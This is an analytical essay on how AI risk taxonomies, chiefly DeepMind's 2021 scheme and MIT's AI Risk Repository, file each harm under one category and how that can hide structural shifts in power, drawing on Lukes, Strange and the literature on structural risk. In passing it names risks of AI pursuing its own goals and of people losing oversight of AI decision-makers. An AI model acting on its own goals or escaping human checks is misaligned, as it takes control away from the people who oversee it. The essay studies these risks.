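# How siloed harm categories in AI risk frameworks can hide cross-cutting structural change

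## How AI risk frameworks sort harms

An AI risk framework is a document that describes the ways AI could cause harm, usually so that people can look for those harms and act on them. Universities, companies and governments have written dozens, most since 2020. Almost all sort harms into categories, and many of the categories recur across frameworks, including bias, privacy, misinformation, criminal misuse, jobs and security.

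Some researchers think this sorting can hide changes that cut across categories. AI may be changing who can influence decisions, and who can refuse or reverse them. Such a change would probably show up under many headings, perhaps only slightly under each, so people who work through the headings one at a time could miss it. How likely they are to miss it depends partly on how the sorting works in practice, which two schemes illustrate. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, published the older one in 2021. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains the other, which grew out of DeepMind's and is far larger.

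### Risk, harm and taxonomy

Writers on AI often use "risk" and "harm" interchangeably. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) separates them using an OECD distinction, in which a risk is the chance of harm and a harm is a risk that has caused damage. A chatbot that might tell a patient the wrong dose of a drug poses a risk, which becomes a harm if a patient takes that dose and falls ill. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the MIT scheme, adapts a definition from the Society for Risk Analysis, under which an AI risk is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. Both definitions of risk concern what may happen, but a heading such as "privacy" generally covers both leaks that might occur and leaks that already have.

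A harm category is a label that a framework uses to group harms of one kind, along with the risks of those harms. A taxonomy is an ordered set of harm categories together with rules for assigning harms to them. Two taxonomies with the same categories can still produce different counts if one allows an entry to appear in several categories and the other allows only one. A framework may contain a taxonomy as well as other material, such as test procedures or instructions about who must act when test results are poor.

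### DeepMind's six areas

DeepMind's taxonomy is an influential historical document. By November 2025, Google Scholar listed 1,106 citations of the 2021 report, more than for any other framework that the MIT group had collected and could look up there. The taxonomy covers language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. A team from several disciplines worked on it from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, well before ChatGPT. They held workshops to foresee what might go wrong, then searched the literature for gaps.

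Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, arrived at 21 risks in six areas, and gave each area a mechanism:

- **Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity.** The model reproduces unjust or hateful patterns in the text it learned from, or works less well for some groups.
- **Information hazards.** The model reveals something true that ought to stay private or secret, such as a person's phone number.
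- **Misinformation harms.** The model assigns a high probability to a false or misleading statement, and somebody believes it.
- **Malicious uses.** A person sets out to do harm with the model, for example through fraud or a disinformation campaign.
- **Human-computer interaction harms.** A user talks to a system that seems human and trusts it too far.
- **Automation, access and environmental harms.** Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others, worsen jobs or consume a lot of energy.

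These areas are defined by different criteria. The first three differ in the content of the model's output, malicious use depends on what a person intended, and the interaction harms depend on the kind of product. The last area covers effects on society at large. Harms that look identical to the people who suffer them can therefore fall into different areas. The shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), puts false statements under misinformation when the user had no malicious intent, and under malicious uses when somebody meant to mislead. A false article about a vaccine would go in one area or the other depending on why it exists, although its readers may come away with the same false belief.

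The conference version also marks each risk as "observed" in language models or "anticipated". In the sixth area, renamed "environmental and socioeconomic harms", only environmental damage counted as observed. Rising inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative work, and unequal access to the benefits were all anticipated. Weidinger and colleagues explained that many risks in this area are more indirect than the others and depend on commercial, economic and social factors, which makes the contribution of language models hard to separate out. They called the evidence mixed. That was a reasonable judgement in 2022, but it meant that the area closest to wealth and power had less evidence behind it than areas such as offensive language, which a researcher could measure by prompting a model and reading the reply.

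The list of anticipated harms also included fraud, help with cyberattacks and illegitimate surveillance. By January 2025, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about AI failures and abuses, held 869 incidents. Rao and colleagues sorted them and found that malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share.

The DeepMind team's scheme covered the operation of language models and deliberately left out most harms from building them, such as the working conditions of the people who label data. The team also excluded dangers that depended on capabilities several years away, so the scheme had no area for an AI system that pursues goals of its own.

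### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By the early 2020s, the problem was too many frameworks. Slattery and colleagues complain that authors use one name for different risks and different names for the same risk. "Privacy," for example, may refer to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data or to freedom from government surveillance, and a safeguard against leaks does little to prevent surveillance. To address this, they collected the existing frameworks and sorted the risks under common headings. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version of this collection appeared in August 2024 with about 770 risks from 43 frameworks. The fourth and current version, from December 2025, has 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

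A systematic search returned 17,288 distinct records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts, using software that put the records most likely to be relevant first. They stopped after 7,945, when they were no longer finding relevant records, and assessed 91 texts in full. Those texts, the papers that they cited or that cited them, and some expert suggestions yielded 43 frameworks. Later recommendations from authors, experts and the public added 31 more.

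The team left out documents that were not in English, covered only one sector or place, or covered only one category of risk. The last exclusion makes sense for a map of the whole field, but it also removes specialised studies, including any that deal only with power.

Five of the researchers then copied the risks out of each framework, keeping the original wording as far as possible. Each of the 1,725 entries is a category or subcategory as one framework presents it. If thirty frameworks include leaked personal data, the database has at least thirty entries on it. The share of entries under a heading therefore measures how often frameworks list that kind of risk, not how often the harm occurs or how bad it is.

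The team developed its headings through best-fit synthesis, which means taking the most suitable existing scheme, trying to file everything under it, and changing it where entries do not fit. They started from DeepMind's 2022 scheme. One researcher filed 100 entries, and the team revised the headings. The same researcher then filed another 100 and, after a further revision, the remaining 577 of that first batch. The most common entries that did not fit concerned failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on AI systems, races between developers, and failures of governance. The team added a seventh domain and several new subdomains as a result.

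DeepMind had a risk called "disparate access to benefits". The MIT team changed this to "unfair distribution of benefits" in its first revision, and to "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" in the next. The repository therefore includes power in one of its 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of coded risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 14% |
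| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks | 13% |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 5% |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% |
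| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

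Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks span several domains. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could belong under misinformation or malicious actors. But they assigned each entry only to its "single most relevant category". In most cases one reviewer made the choice, with discussion where it seemed necessary. The team placed 1,506 of the 1,725 entries (87%). The rest were too vague or did not describe a risk.

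The repository's team has not tested whether outsiders would file the same risks in the same places, and acknowledges that a second coder for each entry would have reduced the chance of bias or error. Rao and colleagues provide a rough check. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, an earlier version of the repository and definitions of the seven domains, and its choice matched the human one 83% of the time. They concluded that many of the mismatches were not really mistakes. For example, the repository files the ability of anonymous actors to accumulate resources online under AI system safety, while the model put it under malicious actors, and either choice is defensible. A language model is an imperfect substitute for a second human coder, but the result suggests that a fair number of entries could reasonably be filed elsewhere.

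### Filing one harm

Another mismatch shows how sorting risks into categories affects information. The entry is a warning that AI-generated content "can lead to the spread of false information, discrimination and bias, privacy leakage".

A researcher first copies the sentence into a row of the database, along with the framework's title and authors and the page number. A coder then confirms that the sentence describes a risk and compares it with the subdomains. "False information" matches the first subdomain of misinformation, "discrimination and bias" matches unfair discrimination, and "privacy leakage" matches compromise of privacy. These three matches fall in three different domains, but the row can hold only one. The MIT team classified the sentence under discrimination and toxicity, while GPT-4o classified it under misinformation.

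The row still contains the original wording, so a reader who searches the text for "privacy" will find the entry and can use the page number to locate the full discussion. But anything that relies on the domain code will miss the other harms. A reader who filters the database for privacy risks will not see the entry, and a chart of the seven domains will count it once, under discrimination. The source also traced all three harms to the spread of synthetic content, and the code does not record this shared origin.

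Listing the entry under all three categories would show that it belongs to each, but would make the shares less clear because they would no longer add up to 100%. The three labels would still not record that one thing produced all three harms. The database also lacks estimates of how likely or severe a risk is and of how risks affect one another. Slattery and colleagues list these gaps among its limitations and describe them as a trade-off for comprehensive coverage.

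### Sorting by cause

The repository has a second taxonomy, which might seem to fill the gap. The team had noticed that some frameworks describe outcomes, such as discrimination, while others describe how and when danger arises, and no single set of headings would hold both. So they built a separate Causal Taxonomy, starting from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It asks three questions about each entry:

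- **Entity:** does the risk come from a decision or action by a human, by an AI system, or by something else or unclear?
- **Intent:** is it an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or is that unstated?
- **Timing:** does it arise before the AI is deployed, afterwards, or at both stages or an unspecified one?

Each entry gets one answer to each question, which allows 27 combinations. When a person uses a language model to write fake news for political gain, the answers are human, intentional and post-deployment. This is the most common combination, at 18% of the risks, ahead of unintended results of AI behaviour after deployment, at 14%. For the warning about synthetic content, the answers would probably be AI, intent unstated and post-deployment.

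Coders recorded what each framework stated or implied, without adding their own view of who was to blame, so the codes are evidence of how people describe risks. The descriptions agree for some subdomains, such as false or misleading information, where 87% of entries attribute the risk to AI systems. Entries on power centralization mostly attribute it to humans (69%) but differ on intent: 35% present it as intentional, 33% present it as unintentional, and 31% leave intent open.

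Although the taxonomy is called "causal", it records only who acted, whether they did so on purpose, and at what stage. It has no field for the conditions that led them to act. An early draft included a question about the "cause" of a risk, but the coders found it too broad to apply consistently and replaced it with "actor", later "entity". As a result, otherwise unrelated risks, such as a phishing scam and a plot to build a biological weapon, can have identical codes. Conversely, suppose a few companies come to supply most of the AI that everyone else uses, and this leads to both higher prices and a large leak of personal data. The two effects could easily receive different codes, and nothing in the database would connect them.

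### From category to silo

Separate labels alone do not stop anyone from looking at two harms together. The MIT researchers put all seven domains into one database, which anyone can sort in any order, and one team wrote up all six of DeepMind's areas.

A silo is a harm category that has its own staff, evidence and thresholds, and whose results nobody combines with those of other categories. A threshold here is the level of damage or danger at which the staff must act. For example, a company's lawyers might count privacy complaints and alert the board when there are more than fifty in a month, while its engineers score the chatbot's answers for offensive language and delay a release if the score is too high. Even if both groups do excellent work, they are silos if nobody is responsible for comparing their results. If a committee reads both sets of results every month and asks what they have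 in common, the groups are specialised teams instead, which is often a sensible arrangement.

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind warned in 2021 that a remedy for one risk can aggravate another, and a year later they described an example. Tools that remove toxic language from a model's training text or output wrongly flag the speech of marginalised groups more often than that of others. A team that measures only toxicity will see its score improve and report a success, while a team that measures how well the model serves different groups will see a decline and may well look for the cause in the training data. Only someone who sees both results will notice that the first team's success may have caused the second team's problem. DeepMind puts both effects in the same one of its six risk areas, so a silo can form around a subcategory as easily as around a whole domain.

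Whether categories turn into silos depends on the people who use them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public page for its risk repository, offers the repository as a common frame of reference for researchers, developers, businesses, evaluators, auditors, policymakers and regulators. Slattery and colleagues suggest that developers use its 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews and that auditors build their protocols around its seven domains. Evidence of actual use is patchy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that policymakers and companies around the world use its resources, and that the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the research, cites them. Rao and colleagues used the DeepMind and MIT headings to sort 2,863 risks that developers had described in their own models' documentation.

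The MIT AI Risk Initiative now applies the repository's categories to reported incidents and to laws and policies, so it is possible to examine how much attention regulators give each category. It has also built a prototype that links these collections with others on remedies and expert opinion. The repository's coding rules are the same whether one reviewer reads all the answers to a 24-item checklist or 24 reviewers each read one and never meet.

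## What makes a change structural, and what counts as a shift in power

### The last step in a causal chain

Before the MIT team devised its causal codes, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, criticised a simpler way of sorting risks by cause. At the time, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that these categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, either a person's misuse of the technology or a system's failure. Policymakers then choose remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. But the chain of causes is often much longer, and somebody could have intervened earlier.

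Their historical example is the European railway system in 1914. Armies needed trains to reach the front, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis in which most governments thought they were defending themselves into a huge war. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If this interpretation is right, the railways contributed to the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

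Zwetsloot and Dafoe use "structure", a term from social science, to mean the environment and incentives that people face. They want analysts to ask both how AI affects structure and how existing structures affect what people do with AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's longest example of how AI affects structure is nuclear deterrence. A country deters attack if it could still strike back afterwards. Better data analysis might let a rival track its missiles and submarines, and its leaders, afraid of losing them, might escalate early in a crisis. A war that began this way might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that it remains to be seen how plausible this is. They also mention that AI could favour big companies and so lead to monopolies, make it more attractive to replace workers with machines, and make personal data easier to collect and sell. The MIT repository has separate subdomains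 for power centralization, employment quality and privacy, so it would probably classify these three economic effects separately, although each results from a change in what is profitable for companies.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of structure affecting AI is a crash in early 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared the car would look worse than competitors' cars if it braked too readily, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that the pressures had to change too.

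More recent papers apply similar reasoning to AI companies in general. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares them with the organisations behind three technological disasters, and argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on research into past disasters to argue that developers should design hazards out of a system where they can, and that the AI field pays too little attention to this. Both papers rely heavily on analogies with past disasters, which make the pattern plausible but cannot establish that any particular AI company is drifting.

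Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest deciding whether structure matters in a given case by imagining that one person or system had behaved differently. It makes sense to focus on that agent if the risk would have been much lower, and on the structure if the risk would have been about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow.

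The result of this test depends on how narrowly the analyst describes the harm. If the Uber engineers had left the emergency brake on, that pedestrian would probably have lived, so the death seems to depend on a few people's choices. But if other engineers under the same pressure would have made similar compromises, the risk of some fatal crash would have been much the same. The test therefore works better for a type of harm over several years than for a single event. It also requires guessing what other people would have done, which is often hard to check.

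### A kind of risk or a kind of cause

Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents. Others began to write about "structural risks" as a third type of risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), for example, sets them beside accident and misuse risks and defines them as risks caused by the way an AI system shapes its broader environment.

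Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, found that this led to confusion. Incentives can contribute to both accidents and misuse, so the three types overlap. It is better to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, since it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. They did find two groupings useful: AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash, and "non-AI" risks that AI helps to cause, such as a nuclear war that starts because AI has undermined deterrence.

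The AI researcher David Krueger objected more strongly to the usual categories. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) is structural in the way that climate change is. Krueger expects fairly ordinary people to accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. This falls between "accident", which suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, and "misuse", which suggests a villain. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's post, Krueger also objected to its description of the Uber crash as an accident, because the engineers must have had some idea that they were making the car less safe.

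Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to Krueger that the words can have the opposite effect. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that no specific person or organisation did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful. The disagreement is partly about connotations, but it matters for policy because somebody who hears "structural" as "nobody's fault" may not look for anyone to hold responsible, even when people made choices, as the Uber engineers and their managers did.

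Two years later, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, listed structural risks as one of four areas, along with misuse, misalignment and mistakes. The paper, which Dafoe co-authored, turns the 2019 test into a definition. Structural risks are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. Shah and colleagues stress that the four areas overlap and are "not a categorization". But they leave structural risks out of the paper's scope, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to create. That limit is reasonable for a technical paper, but it also shows how easily a way of looking at risk can become a separate category. Once structural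 risks had their own name and definition, the team could set them aside and work on misuse and misalignment.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, tries to combine the two views. Kilian calls structural risks a distinct category but also writes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. The paper sorts structural risks by what comes first, which may be a condition in society, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model, or an AI system, such as a social media algorithm that gradually changes what people want to see. It also includes feedback loops, in which social conditions and AI systems make each other worse. Kilian admits that deciding what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

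In a later comment under the 2022 post, Clarke called the term a mostly unnecessary abstraction. Clarke argued that things go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and that people should just make sure they consider each.

That advice is close to treating "structural" as a kind of cause, which seems the better option. The Uber crash can then be an accident with structural causes, and nobody has to decide whether it was mostly accidental or mostly structural. This approach also makes more sense for finding changes that cut across headings, because an analyst can ask about structural causes for every entry, whereas a "structural risk" heading would contain only what somebody had already recognised as structural.

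On this view, a risk is structural if it arises because a technology changes the environment in which people act, or because that environment shapes the technology. It can exist when nobody misuses the technology and nothing malfunctions. A structural change is a lasting change in the incentives, dependencies or options that people and institutions face. It may be for the better, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest looking for structural benefits as well as risks.

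### Systemic risk and accumulated harm

A risk is systemic because of how much it threatens and structural because of how it arises, though many writers use the two terms loosely for the same worries. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, used "structural risk" as one of its search terms for literature on systemic risk, for example. If a terrorist planned a pandemic with a chatbot's help, the risk would be systemic because it would threaten a whole society, but the immediate cause would be misuse. If the only large employer in a small town starts hiring through software whose decisions applicants cannot question, the change is structural, but it may affect nobody outside the town.

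In finance, systemic risk usually means the risk that connected failures could bring down the whole financial system. The EU AI Act gives the term a different and quite narrow legal meaning. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to areas such as public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models. A monopoly on specialised software for reading X-rays could limit hospitals' options for decades and still not meet this definition.

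Harm can also accumulate without any structural change. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose to a thousand patients instead of one, the harm is far greater, but patients may still have the same doctors to turn to. Harms can also interact. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a scenario in which disinformation, concentrated wealth and other harms make one another worse, so the total damage is greater than if each had occurred alone. Such interactions might cause a structural change, or they might only increase the harm.

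Small steps sometimes add up to a structural change. Suppose two firms supply twenty hospitals, and some of the hospitals using the more expensive firm switch, one by one, to the cheaper one. Each switch matters little to the other nineteen hospitals, but eventually the more expensive firm has too few customers to stay in business. When it closes, all twenty hospitals lose an alternative, including those that never used it.

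### What counts as power

A structural change does not always shift power. The railway timetables put pressure on several governments at once without obviously giving any of them power over the others. Whether power has shifted depends on what power is, which political theorists have disputed for decades. *Power* (Lukes, 2005; first published in 1974) compares three views, each broader than the last.

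On the one-dimensional view, powerful people are those who win open disagreements. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied this view to New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s, studying decisions on urban renewal, school desegregation and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who got proposals adopted and who blocked other people's, and he counted those with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Different groups won on different issues, which Dahl's school took as evidence that there was no single ruling elite. This method is similar to going through a taxonomy of harms one heading at a time. Lukes accepts that it could reveal a ruling elite, since a group that won on every issue would show up in the count. But it can detect only the power that people use in open conflicts.

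Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who held a two-dimensional view, pointed out that people also have power if they can keep a complaint off the agenda, for example through procedures that confine debate to safe topics. To find this sort of power, a researcher has to look for grievances that people hold privately or have given up on, as well as for votes and vetoes.

Lukes's own, three-dimensional view adds the power to prevent grievances from arising at all, by shaping people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences" so that they accept their position. One objection is that a researcher may be unable to tell these people from those who are really content. Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, complained that analysts could accuse a whole class of "false consciousness" whenever it disagreed with them. Lukes thinks the idea is still sound with some refinement, but this dimension is the hardest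 to measure. If millions of people come to share an AI assistant's political opinions, researchers can measure that agreement with a survey, but they cannot tell from the survey alone whether the assistant persuaded people with good arguments or its developer gained power over what they want.

In 1974, Lukes defined the exercise of power as affecting someone in a way contrary to their interests. By the second edition of his book, he considered this a mistake, because power is a capacity that someone may have and never use, and because powerful people can advance others' interests as well as damage them. A company can gain power over its customers while treating them well, and an AI risk framework that lists only harms gives its users nothing to record until the treatment gets worse.

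The British political economist Susan Strange was more interested in structural power, which she described as "the power to decide how things shall be done", than in relational power, which lets one party get another to do something it otherwise would not. Gwynn quotes this definition in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, along with Strange's four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit, and knowledge, beliefs and ideas. One of Strange's examples is the insurance market Lloyd's of London. Anyone who needs insurance has to accept its way of handling large risks, without Lloyd's having to order them to. Structural power in this sense belongs to particular people or organisations, while a structural cause may belong to nobody, as with the railway timetables, which no one had designed to start a war.

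A shift in power is a lasting change in who can influence outcomes and who can refuse, contest or reverse them. Influence includes setting the terms, as Strange described, as well as winning arguments. People can refuse only if they have a tolerable alternative, and can contest a decision only if someone is obliged to hear the objection. People who can reverse an arrangement next year have given up much less than people who cannot. "Lasting" excludes temporary advantages, such as a shortage that lets a supplier dictate its prices for a month.

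The definition is hard to apply to Lukes's third dimension of power. People may keep every formal right to refuse but no longer want to, and whether they have lost power depends on how they changed their minds. The definition is easier to apply to the loss of alternatives, because researchers can use indicators such as market shares and the cost of changing supplier.

### Who gains, and compared with whom

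Power concentration is a shift in power towards a few people, firms or states. Human disempowerment is a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or the state as AI systems take over roles that people used to fill. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* similarly separates "power", which covers concentration among those who own or control AI, from "control", which covers AI acting against human interests. Human disempowerment is broader than "control" in this sense, because people could also lose influence to systems that do what their users ask. Shah and colleagues list this possibility among structural risks, noting that AI may take over more and more political and economic responsibilities. Several theories of gradual disempowerment try to explain how this could happen.

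Concentration of power and loss of human influence can occur separately or together. If a dictator replaces disloyal officials with AI systems that obey every order, power becomes more concentrated, but a human still has it. If thousands of competing banks all let AI systems decide who gets a loan, and no employee understands the decisions well enough to overrule them, people have lost influence without any one bank gaining much over the rest. Both can happen when a ruler who relies on AI systems gradually loses the ability to check what they do.

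Losses of power can be absolute or relative. A loss is absolute if people can influence or refuse less than before, and relative if they can do as much as before, or more, but others have gained more. Suppose an AI tool lets a tenants' association challenge ten unfair rent increases a month instead of two, while another lets the landlord issue a thousand increases instead of fifty. The association can do more than before, but most tenants are probably worse off. Relative losses matter most when people compete or bargain. They matter little when, for example, a new tool lets everyone translate foreign newspapers and some people read more of them than others.

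### Three cases

A hospital chatbot might recommend the usual dose of a drug to a patient with kidney disease because it has access only to the digital records, and a doctor mentioned the disease to a nurse only in conversation. Shah and colleagues warn about this kind of missing context. They would call the wrong answer a mistake, because the system did not know that its output would do harm and produced it so quickly that the surrounding circumstances hardly changed in the meantime. A nurse who checked the dose could have prevented the harm. The harm may be serious, but it does not shift power, because the patient can still complain, sue or ask a different doctor.

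The mistake would have a structural cause, however, if the hospital had dismissed its dose-checking staff because rival hospitals had cut costs that way. Patients would also have lost one way of getting a bad decision reversed. An incident report that recorded only the wrong answer would look the same in both cases.

In the second case, a firm becomes the only supplier of software that reads hospital scans. Suppose the software is cheaper and more accurate than the radiologists it replaces, and patients benefit. Nobody misuses it, and it works as intended. But once the last rival has closed and the radiologists have found other work, a hospital that rejects the firm's new contract will have to stop treating some of its patients. This is a structural change, and power has shifted from the hospitals to the firm, even if the firm never raises its prices, because the hospitals could no longer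 refuse if it did. If a competitor could enter the market within a few months, the hospitals' loss of power would be temporary. As long as people run the firm and doctors can overrule the software, this is power concentration without human disempowerment.

The one-agent test gives different results before and after the monopoly forms. While the rival was still in business, no single hospital could have saved it by remaining a customer, so by this test its failure looks structural. Once the monopoly exists, the firm's chief executive can set the price for every hospital. If the firm then doubles the price, that one person could have prevented the harm by deciding differently, so the harm is not structural under Shah and colleagues' definition. Yet the chief executive has this power over the hospitals only because of an earlier structural change. As power becomes more concentrated, more harms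 will look like one agent's fault, so an analyst should ask how the firm gained its power as well as how it used it.

The third case is a tool that gives workers and employers equal new abilities, such as a job-matching service that helps workers find vacancies and employers find applicants. Whether it shifts the balance of power depends on what each side can do with those abilities. Suppose a worker could earn £400 a week elsewhere, the employer would pay up to £700 before preferring to hire someone else, and they agree on the midpoint, £550. If the tool raises what the worker could earn elsewhere by £50 and lowers the employer's limit by £50, the midpoint is still £550. But if there are many applicants and the employer's limit falls by £150, to £550, the midpoint between that and the worker's £450 is £500. The worker has then lost power relative to the employer but not in absolute terms,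 because the wage is lower even though the better-paid alternative makes the job easier to refuse.

The tool could also help workers more than employers. If it checks employment contracts for illegal clauses, it may add little for an employer that already has lawyers but a lot for a worker who could never afford one. Either way, both sides may come to depend on the company that runs it. If that company decides which vacancies and applicants appear first, and nobody can realistically hire or find work without it, the company has gained structural power in Strange's sense, even if the balance of power between workers and employers hasn't changed.

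## The argument that separate categories hide a shift in power

The job-matching company could gain its power without leaking data, breaking a law or treating anyone worse than before. An official who checked it against a list of harms might find nothing wrong. The argument that separate categories hide a shift in power starts from cases like this. It has four premises:

1. When people use a risk framework, they file each harm under one category.
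2. Different people assess each category, and each group has its own threshold.
3. Some shifts in power show up only as small effects in several categories, or do no harm that any category covers.
4. Nobody has the job of combining the results.

If all four are true, every group can report an acceptable level of risk while power continues to shift.

Several authors argue for parts of this view. One of the clearest versions about AI is in *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). EU rules on AI and digital services deal mainly with technical risks, illegal content and harm to identifiable individuals, so risks that build up across a whole population mostly "fall between established legal categories". A shop's product rankings and a video app's recommendations may both be legal. But many such decisions together can change what people see and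 buy, and regulators will struggle to trace the result to one company or one breach.

The board concludes that the resulting market power is "largely invisible" within the EU's safety and digital rules. This claim is narrow because the analysis deliberately excludes competition law, the branch of EU law that deals most directly with market power. The board also acknowledges that there is still little evidence of how these influences affect trade.

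### One heading for each harm

One objection to the first premise is that many taxonomies allow overlap. When Slattery and colleagues collected frameworks, they noticed that many authors cared more about covering every risk than about keeping categories separate, so the same risk could fall into several categories. Some taxonomies, including the MIT one, also list power explicitly.

Classifications outside AI overlap too. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied how people classify diseases, nursing work and, in apartheid South Africa, race. An ideal classification, they write, follows consistent principles and has categories that don't overlap and together cover everything. They found no working system that met these conditions and doubted that any could. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD), for example, which health authorities use to record causes of death,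 follows at least four principles at once.

But overlap becomes a problem when people have to count. A patient may die of several things together, and a 1927 manual on such deaths listed about 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations. According to Bowker and Star, complete instructions for filling in a death certificate would have taken 61 volumes of 1,000 pages each, and most doctors find the task boring. In practice, people simplify, as the MIT team did when it gave each entry a single code, and as managers do when they make one person responsible for each problem.

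The premise is therefore false of taxonomies in general, but fairly accurate when people use one to produce statistics or divide up work.

### Separate judgements

The premise that different people assess each category also has counterexamples. The European Commission enforces EU competition law, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the duties of the largest online platforms. Several AI companies have published frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for and how they will respond. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes how OpenAI's framework has a single Safety Advisory Group judge a model's risk, based on reports about its capabilities and safeguards. Not every category has a precise threshold, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these company frameworks typically set no explicit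 numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

However, people who see all the results can still decide on them one at a time. OpenAI has separate capability thresholds and safeguard guidelines for each category of danger it tracks, and the 2025 evaluation criticizes the company for giving no detail on the criteria its advisory group will use. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group's members will look for connections between the categories or approve the reports one by one.

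Research communities can be separate too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, observes that researchers usually treat existential risks as distinct from social risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, and have done little to study how the two are related. Kasirzadeh argues that many moderate disruptions could gradually weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers who expect a single decisive catastrophe could miss this build-up, as could those who study one social harm at a time. Kasirzadeh's subject is collapse rather than a shift in power, but the reasoning is similar.

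### Small effects, or none

Much of the evidence that would reveal a shift in power may never reach the people who assess each category. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) gives several reasons. People often cannot tell that an AI system has treated them unfairly, because they do not know how the system works or even that a company used it. Those who do find out may decide that their loss is too small to justify a challenge, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. Others accept the practice because they get something in return. A practice that affects millions of people may therefore produce only a few complaints.

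Complete records would not entirely solve this. Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals, the sum of such harms across a group, and harm to society as a whole. A biased facial recognition system used by police can harm the people it misidentifies. It can also damage the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Adding up individual complaints would not capture that damage. A loss of alternatives can be similar, because when a supplier closes, even hospitals that never used it lose an option.

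Small effects can also reinforce one another. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, imagines a government organisation whose analysts start using language models to forecast geopolitics. Such forecasts rarely get clear feedback, so mistakes are hard to spot and the analysts come to trust the tool. Their managers then cut back on human forecasting to save money, so fewer people are able to notice later mistakes. Other organisations adopt the tool because they fear being left behind, and eventually many make similar decisions based on the same advice.

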